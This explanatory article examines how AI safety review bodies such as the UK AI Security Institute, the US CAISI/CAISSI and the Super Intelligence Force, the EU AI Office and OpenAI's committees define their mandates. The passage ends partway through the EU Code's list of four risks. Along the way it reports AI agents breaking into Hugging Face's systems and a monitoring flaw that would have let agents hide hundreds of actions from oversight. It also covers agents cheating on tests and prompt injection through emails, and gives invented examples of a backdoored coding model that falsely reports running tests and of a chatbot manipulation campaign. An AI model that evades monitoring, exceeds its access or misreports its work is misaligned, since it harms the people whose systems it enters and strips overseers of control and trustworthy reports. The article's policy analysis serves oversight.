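# How AI safety review bodies in governments and companies define their mandates

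## What a safety review body is and what its mandate contains

An AI safety review body is an institute, office, task force, committee or internal group that examines and reports on AI systems or a developer's safety work. Governments run some of these bodies, AI companies run others, and a few are independent organisations that work inside a company by agreement. They deal mostly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

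A safety review body's mandate, or remit, consists of the subjects it must review and the powers it has to review them. The text that sets the mandate is called the terms of reference, and it may be a statute, an executive order, a ministerial statement, a charter or a company policy. Who can change the mandate depends on the type of document. A legislature must vote to amend a statute, but a minister can reissue a statement and a company can rewrite its own policy. Governments and companies often revised mandates in 2025 and 2026, so any description of a mandate needs a date.

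### Origins

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, unveiled around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Safety evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas such as cyber-attack or biological misuse, were central to their work on research, standards and international cooperation. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*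 (2024), experts from nine countries and the European Union were to hold the first meeting of a network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024.

That description is now out of date. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

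The governments at Bletchley had also signed a declaration of their concerns. They put cybersecurity and biotechnology first, and added that frontier systems may "amplify risks such as disinformation". The founding text therefore included harm to public knowledge, but as something AI makes worse rather than as a danger in its own right. By 2024, as Araujo and colleagues noted, some analysts already thought the institutes were too specialised and feared they would neglect issues such as fairness and bias.

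### Kinds of body

A state testing institute runs its own tests on models and advises government, but it does not license anything. The standard example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology ministry. A regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, has legal powers over the companies it reviews. Araujo and colleagues judged the AI Office's mandate much broader and stronger than those of the first institutes, because it regulates AI across the EU market. Part of its work concerns systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

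A government task force is temporary and usually draws on several departments. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump named Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and said it would reach out to groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. It has 120 days to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relied on press accounts of the charter because the White House had released few details.

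Companies can assign safety review to a board committee, an internal group or an external auditor. A board committee consists of directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, can delay a model's release, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). An internal review group works below the board and examines the evidence on a model. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's decisions on whether its protections suffice "may be reviewed" with this group, but that wording does not commit OpenAI to doing so. An external auditor comes from another organisation, such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has done such work at OpenAI.

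On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that combines the three company arrangements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarized it as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to have an internal team that checks its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from both. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company still negotiates terms with the people who will examine it.

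### The parts of a mandate

A mandate has seven parts: the body's purpose, what it reviews, what triggers a review, its access to models and documents, its power to act, whom it reports to, and its duty to publish. Terms of reference seldom set these out so clearly, and when one is missing, whoever runs the body or owns the model usually decides the matter.

A mandate's purpose is the reason for the review, and it can include competing aims. The Super Intelligence Force, for example, must report on both the risks of AI and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. A mandate's subjects are the things the body reviews. The Force's reported list is organized largely by sector, including finance, energy, transport, agriculture and water. The White House accord lists types of danger: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended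 ways. A list of sectors can cover an ordinary fault in a bank's software that a list of dangers would leave out, but it can miss a weapons risk that belongs to no sector.

A trigger is the event that starts a review. The obvious trigger is the release of a new model, but companies use models internally before they sell them. OpenAI's November 2026 procedure therefore requires a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than single models, in an exercise designed to recur periodically instead of being tied to releases. A measurement can also be a trigger. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. The level of capability or harm at which a framework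 or a law requires action is called a threshold.

Access varies more than any other part of the mandate. Some reviewers can only type prompts and read the replies, as a customer could, while others can inspect the model's internal workings, code and training data, and question the staff who built it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to try this deeper access. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and worked on company devices that never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Chatting with the model probably would not have revealed it. OpenAI told the two groups that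 it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Access also includes time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated, with a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

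A review body's powers can range from giving advice to delaying a release to legal enforcement, which a regulator can use. These powers also affect its access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. A body in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it tests.

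A review body's reporting line determines who hears its findings first, and it can change while the written mandate stays the same. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the Commerce Department's CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) feared that politicians might alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

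More review bodies publish their findings than are required to. In late 2026, AISI wrote to the British prime minister about the growing risks of AI, and it published the letter because he asked it to (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). An auditor's freedom to publish depends on its contract with the company. After evaluating an OpenAI model in June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had changed none of its conclusions at the company's request. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should therefore not consider the evaluation "robust formal oversight". OpenAI received a 61-page report from the summer pilot, and the public received a broad summary with redactions. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material.

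Newer contracts are somewhat better on this point. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, introduced four outside assessors, among them Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI also selects those employees.

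### One charter, changed a clause at a time

Take an invented country whose technology minister sets up a Model Review Panel with the following charter.

1. Purpose: to advise the minister whether new models endanger the public.
2. Subjects: help with weapons and help with cyber-attacks.
3. Trigger: a developer's notice that it will release a model in 30 days.
4. Access: the finished model, through the interface that customers use.
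5. Power to act: the panel may recommend a delay.
6. Reporting line: to the minister.
7. Publication: a summary, once the developer has removed its trade secrets.

A developer gives notice of a new coding model that its employees have already used for four months. Nobody at the company knows that an outsider planted a few hundred files in the public code the model was trained on, or that the model now writes a faulty password check whenever a certain comment appears at the top of a file. The model also tends to report running tests that it never ran.

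Under the current charter, the panel asks the model for help with cyber-attacks, measures how good the help is, and reports to the minister. It will almost certainly miss the planted files, because its testers have no reason to type the particular comment that would reveal them. If the testers also had the training data, and the other clauses stayed the same, they might find the files, although the developer's lawyers may object that a faulty password check is not "help with cyber-attacks". If the minister instead adds the accuracy of a model's reports about its own work to the subjects the panel reviews, the testers can catch the false claims about tests through the ordinary customer interface. Replacing the 30-day notice with a quarterly review would reveal neither fault, but it would let the panel measure the model's skill at cyber-attacks months earlier, while only the developer's own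 staff were using it.

The remaining clauses affect a review's findings less directly. A panel that could block a release would probably get fuller answers to its questions. Publishing its methods in full would not help the panel find more in this review, but an outside researcher might notice that nobody had looked for hidden triggers, and the next review could test for them. A second purpose, such as promoting the national software industry, would not change the tests but might change how the panel interprets a borderline result.

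### Families of harm

Most review bodies began with catastrophic and security risks, which are mass-casualty weapons, serious cyber-attacks, and AI systems acting outside human control. In December 2026 AISI disclosed that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest cyber-attack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting attackers, so the result measures the models' capability, not how likely an attack on a real firm is to succeed. AISI still regards it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the models did original security research of a kind its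 testers had not seen before. The Hugging Face break-in, the corresponding case for loss of control, had a real target.

Training-data integrity is the assurance that the data a model learned from is what its developer believes it to be, and that nobody has tampered with it. Data poisoning means planting material in that data to change how the model behaves. The planted files in the invented charter, for example, produce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told CAISI to look for backdoors, but MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists this task as concerning the AI systems of adversaries. A backdoor that an outsider had planted in an American model would have to be covered under another heading. Assessors who can see training data do not necessarily check it for tampering.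 OpenAI gives its outside assessors access to training data where an evaluation needs it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but Apollo's question about training is whether it gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, not whether an outsider interfered with the data.

A model is truthful to the extent that what it says is true, and honest to the extent that it says what its own internal evidence supports. A model that learned chemistry from an outdated textbook may therefore be honest but wrong. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can reduce both truthfulness and honesty. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models, including tests for hallucination, the generation of inaccurate information. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s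 AI Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but had higher hallucination rates, especially without web browsing. A reviewer who counts only false statements will prefer the model that declines more often, even if its users learn less from it.

Epistemic harm is damage to the ability of people or a society to form true beliefs and to know whom to trust. One cause is harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change beliefs or behaviour at scale by deceptive or otherwise illegitimate means. AISI has studied one part of this by running large-scale experiments on how conversational models persuade people. As an example of harmful manipulation, a campaign to close a hospital might run thousands of chatbot accounts that pose as local residents. Each account would send each voter the accurate reports of the hospital's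 mistakes most likely to frighten that voter, without ever mentioning the patients who recovered.

Every report in that campaign is true and nobody has tampered with the training data, but the voters end up with a false picture of the hospital and of what their neighbours think. The poisoned coding model is dangerous, but a faulty password check is not a statement, so it can't be true or false. A chatbot that gives one traveller the wrong train time is untruthful, but nobody has tampered with it and its error has little effect on what a society knows.

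The three can also occur together. Someone could plant web pages with a wrong drug dose, a model could learn the dose from them, and thousands of patients and then their doctors could come to rely on it. That single act would have corrupted the data, produced false output and damaged public knowledge. A reviewer could catch the error by checking the model's answers against a medical reference. The same check would miss the password fault, which a reviewer could find only by examining the training data or happening to guess the trigger, and it would pass every message in the hospital campaign. To detect the campaign, a reviewer would need to know who was running the accounts and what the voters had come to believe.

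## Government bodies whose remit the executive sets

Ministers and presidents can create an AI testing body without a new law because they already control departments with staff, a budget and a general responsibility for technology. They can set up a unit inside one of these departments and tell it what to work on. Britain's science minister can change what AISI works on by instruction and then inform Parliament in a written statement, on which members do not vote. The US commerce secretary has similar freedom over CAISI, which sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. An American president can also instruct federal agencies by executive order.

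None of these instruments can override a statute or release money that the legislature has not approved. A minister or president also cannot use them to give an institute a legal right to access a company's model unless an existing law provides one. Most of the testing described here therefore depends on companies agreeing to it.

The advantage of an executive remit is speed. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), and the Force adopted its charter 11 days later. But the executive or a successor can also revoke a remit quickly. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. A less obvious weakness is that nobody has to write an executive remit down in one place, so it builds up in statements, letters, press releases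 and slides that do not always agree.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In November 2023, the British government published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding policy paper. The risks it describes range from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of people losing control of AI. The institute's evaluations were to include AI's effects on society.

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a written statement to Parliament, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. In the letter, Kyle (2025) defined the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples in both documents were chemical and biological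 weapons built with the help of AI, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle's statement and letter differ on whether the remit had changed. In the statement, he said the new name better described "the priorities they have always focussed on", and added that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In the letter, he called the renaming a change that met public expectations, and wrote of the institute's future work that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His claim about the past is mostly fair, since Araujo and colleagues found that the early institutes centred their work on safety evaluations. But he did not mention that the government had published a wider range of subjects and was now narrowing it.

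Kyle told Parliament that his department would handle the work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which concerns the safe adoption of AI across the economy. He did not mention misinformation in either text, so one of the subjects named in 2023 dropped out of the official description without being explicitly removed or reassigned. Perhaps he meant "freedom of speech" to cover misinformation, because a government institute that rules on which claims are false can look like a censor.

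It did not drop out of the work entirely. AISI's research agenda of May 2025 included human influence and the resilience of society, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, and the institute has since studied how chatbots persuade people. The phrase "will not focus on" sets a priority without forbidding anything, so staff could keep studying part of what the minister no longer mentioned, or stop without anyone having to tell Parliament.

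Kyle also launched a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crime and security issues that threaten British citizens. The new remit therefore goes beyond catastrophes to include crimes such as fraud, which does far less damage per case than a biological weapon. Kyle kept loss of control in the remit too, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

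The partners he named reinforce the emphasis on security. They include the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which works with the institute on dual-use science. None of them works mainly on public information or the media. AISI researchers who wanted to study AI and elections would find fewer obvious colleagues across government than those who wanted to study malware.

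Kyle wrote that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Developers of open models publish the files needed to run them, so AISI can download and test these models without permission. Closed models stay on their developers' computers, and AISI has no legal power to demand them, so it needs the developer's consent to test them. Kyle acknowledged this in the statement, describing the work as rooted in partnerships with the leading companies. These partnerships have given AISI substantial access. The two OpenAI models that completed its hardest cyber-attack test, for example, ran without their usual safeguards, which a tester using the public version could not have arranged.

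AISI also has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISSI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in an article América TeVé carried in Spanish, that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That would put AISI's at roughly $80 million.

### The American centre under three names

When the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it gave the institute the job of developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute was also to provide environments in which researchers could test for emerging risks. Authentication helps protect public knowledge because it helps people find out whether a photograph or recording is real. The institute's initial remit, like that of its British counterpart, therefore went beyond weapons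 and cyber-attacks.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replaced that purpose in June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security". He did not say what censorship he meant. The renamed CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while ensuring that commercial systems stayed secure, and would be industry's main government contact for testing.

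Lutnick gave the centre six tasks:

- to develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security;
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
- to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
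- to coordinate testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

The centre was to concentrate its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, but "demonstrable" narrows it. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps a novice with a synthesis, but it is much harder to demonstrate in a laboratory that a model will evade human control next year, or that a population is losing its ability to tell true reports from false ones. The sixth task is also in tension with the second, since the centre both tests American companies' products for danger and argues for those companies against foreign regulators.

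By March 2026 the commercial and strategic side of the remit had grown more prominent. In a presentation for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas, none of which contains the word "safety": the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment favourable to American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries.

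The centre's daily work had changed less than that list suggests. It still tested models for dangerous capabilities in cyber-attack, chemistry and biology. Memoranda of understanding with frontier developers gave it privileged access to models before and after release. The developers also waived their terms of service so that its staff could try to break through a model's safeguards, which customer contracts usually forbid. CAISI shared the results confidentially. It also chaired TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group whose other members came from the departments of homeland security, energy and defence, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

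Some of CAISI's research went beyond the headline risks. It built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether an attacker could take over an AI agent through the material the agent reads. For example, an agent asked to summarise someone's email might find a message containing hidden instructions and follow those instead. CAISI's program for these tests repeatedly alters its attacks and keeps the more successful ones, which lets CAISI measure how much effort it takes to exploit each model. NIST warned that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts in this way.

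CAISI also published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standardized tests. This is close to a study of dishonest behaviour, though honesty was not in the centre's remit. The centre took up cheating as a measurement problem, because it makes test scores inaccurate.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, and "eliminate references to misinformation", diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. Kyle had left misinformation out of his texts without comment, whereas the American government ordered its removal in writing. The same plan asked NIST to consider turning a program on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) into a formal guideline and a benchmark for forensic examiners. NIST wanted a test of detection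 tools that would stand up in court. The plan also asked for evaluations of Chinese models for political talking points. American officials were therefore still interested in false content when it concerned trial evidence or a foreign government's narrative, despite ordering the removal of the general term from the guidance.

The centre's third name came with a change in terminology across the federal government. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits. Trump's stated reason was that the new term better captures "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of these technologies".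 The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, so the change gave the renamed centre no new systems to examine. The order does not apply to statutes, and agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or presidential orders, so anyone tracing the centre's remit now has to search under both terms.

The centre has continued at least one project under its newest name that began under its first. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem.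 They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as having a possible harmful use, and whether they answered did not depend on how the likely risk compared with the benefit.

DualChem also illustrates how much of a remit is decided below the level of ministers. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Officials could have chosen another subject without changing Lutnick's statement.

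### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the testing of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. A small group of national security officials builds a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model meets the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model". If it does, and its developer has agreed to take part, the government asks the developer to make the model available for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", a group of companies that receive it early and include operators of critical infrastructure.

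Companies take part voluntarily and could offer less than the maximum of 30 days. The order also leaves most kinds of danger outside this procedure. A model that was unusually good at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would not meet a threshold for cyber capabilities, although CAISSI could still test it under its own agreements. Because the 30 days lead up to a release, the procedure would not cover a powerful model that a company used only internally.

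A White House official said in August that the testing framework was complete and had met its deadline, and that talks on next steps were under way. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that this came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. Trump had ordered the framework before those break-ins. Because the benchmark and the threshold are classified, people outside the government cannot tell whether the tests would have given any warning of the break-ins.

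Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists analysis, objected mainly to the role of the NSA director, who helps set the standard and also makes the final decision on which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. She proposed that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, act as independent assessors, with security-cleared officials still making the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and technical staff. She accepted that another layer of review would take time and money.

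Her proposal would probably improve the technical quality of the tests, and it would keep the assessors independent of the companies. It would do less to make them independent of the government, since the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. She also recommended that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. That would be easier to adopt, because it would reveal nothing about the classified tests.

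### CAISSI in late 2026

By the autumn CAISI had lost much of its public role, although nobody had formally taken it away. An Associated Press article in América TeVé reported that the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. The centre had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

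None of this required a change to the terms of reference. Lutnick's six tasks include leading evaluations but not publishing them, and the agreements with developers already provided for confidential results. If Congress had required publication by statute, the centre would have had to explain its silence or break the law. Without that requirement, members of Congress can ask questions, but the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press.

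OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might have good reasons to want this, such as getting expert advice on threats that only the government knows about. A favourable report from a public body is also worth more to it than one it commissioned. But Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that the mission of the government's testers is unclear when the largest companies are also building their own evaluation teams and hiring outside evaluators. He asked what role government testing then plays.

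The Associated Press compared CAISSI with the American car safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls with test dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. No comparable standard test exists for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the final booking is correct, so they would miss a serious error made along the way. Examining every step the agent took is more laborious, and CAISSI, with $10 million and no permanent director, is poorly placed to develop that method.

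### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). If its 120 days to report began that day, they end on 12 February 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the White House described the group itself as established for 120 days, so the Force may cease to exist when it delivers its report.

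At the meeting the Force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. Gold listed the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The first two also appear in Lutnick's statement. The third is new at this level of the American government, and the published accounts do not define it. It plainly covers an agent that escapes its developer's supervision, and it could also cover an agent that gives its operators a false account of its actions. A chatbot that tells patients the wrong dose would fit less well, because nobody has lost control of it. The White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds "and other concerns" to the subjects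 to be evaluated, which gives the council some freedom to go further.

The Force divided the rest of its work among its leaders. Clayton, who chairs it, runs a working group on the White House accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, leads a committee on reporting and response. Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, leads one on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. The Labor Department is responsible for effects on jobs and the economy. CNA also reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, will lead the risk study.

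Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times, and Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. None of the four leaders comes from NIST or CAISSI, the part of the government with the most experience of testing models for a civilian department. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael presents model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, which he thinks overshadows the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's committee and the Force's stated plans to consult consumer and civil liberties groups are some evidence against his view. But consulting those groups does not oblige the Force to publish anything, and its report goes to Trump and his chief of staff,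 Susie Wiles.

Michael's committee could produce the most concrete result. It is to design a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Hindustan Times described a charter that proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings. According to the White House, however, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Still, The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quotes its leaders warning the companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

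The Force cannot enforce that warning by itself. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against any wrongdoing, but those agencies can use only the powers that Congress has given them. The FTC can pursue a company for deceiving its customers, which might include making false claims about what a model does. It is less clear which existing law a company would break by waiting a month to tell the White House about a jailbreak. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by authorization from Congress.

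The Justice Department has since set up its own body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which it announced on 5 November 2026 on the basis of a memorandum dated 13 October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions. The task force organizes the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps the department's offices from interfering with one another's investigations, and recommends enforcement priorities. It is the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It takes over the work of an AI task force that the attorney general announced in January, and it writes guidance on prosecution and advises on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

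The task force focuses on misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. One would expect such a remit from prosecutors, who need a defendant. If someone deliberately poisoned a model's training data with false information, the task force would have a suspect to look for, but there might be no crime to investigate if the model picked up the same information by accident and repeated it to millions of people.

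### Other national institutes and their network

Several other governments have kept a wider range of subjects in their institutes' official texts. In September 2024, Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety. Its ten headings include security and robustness, but also fairness, privacy, data quality, and the prevention of misinformation and manipulation. An evaluator following the guide would therefore have reason to examine a model's data and the truth of its output even if the model posed no threat to national security. The guide is voluntary, and good tests may not exist for every problem it lists.

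Singapore's institute, at Nanyang Technological University, does research in areas including content assurance, which covers ways to establish where content came from and whether AI produced it. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that works through universities and other partners. The institute is part of a national programme that also supports projects on bias and deepfake detection. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and much of its work is funding research rather than testing companies' models before release.

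These institutes cooperate through an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, its members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name describes the members' shared methods and mentions no particular harm, so a government that tests for misinformation and one that has removed the word "misinformation" from its guidance can both belong.

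## Review duties and remits written into law

A legislature can give a review body powers that a minister cannot, such as a right to demand a model from an unwilling developer. It can also require developers to assess certain dangers, report accidents or pay for an audit, and fine those who fail. To do any of this, it has to define the danger fairly exactly, because a company facing a large fine will argue about whether a particular harm fits the words of the law. Kyle, by contrast, could give AISI a broad subject and leave the details to the staff.

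A statute takes longer to change than a ministerial letter, so writing a remit into law protects it from the next minister but also makes a bad definition harder to correct. Legislatures can still replace the law. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

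Legislators can also create a testing centre by law without using their power to make companies accept its tests. The House bill to establish CAISSI by statute would leave every company free to refuse them.

### The European definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model.

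The definition mentions no particular weapon or crime, but Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives examples. These include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, cyber-attacks, help with weapons, models that copy themselves, harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. A regulator could therefore cite Recital 110 to show that the legislature had false content in mind, but would still have to show that the falsehoods met all three conditions.

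The first condition is probably the hardest for false content to meet. Suppose a frontier model and a much older one both give patients the same wrong drug dose. The error could injure many people, but the frontier model's developer could argue that the error has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, since the old model makes it too. That argument would be weaker if the new model were so generally reliable that doctors had stopped checking its answers, and weaker still for a model that could persuade voters far better than its predecessors.

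Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of either kind of model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models put on the market before the duties took effect.

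### How the Code of Practice reduces the definition to four risks

A duty to assess every systemic risk is hard to carry out without knowing which risks to start with, so independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter explains how a developer can meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

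Every signatory must treat four risks as systemic for each model the chapter covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems;
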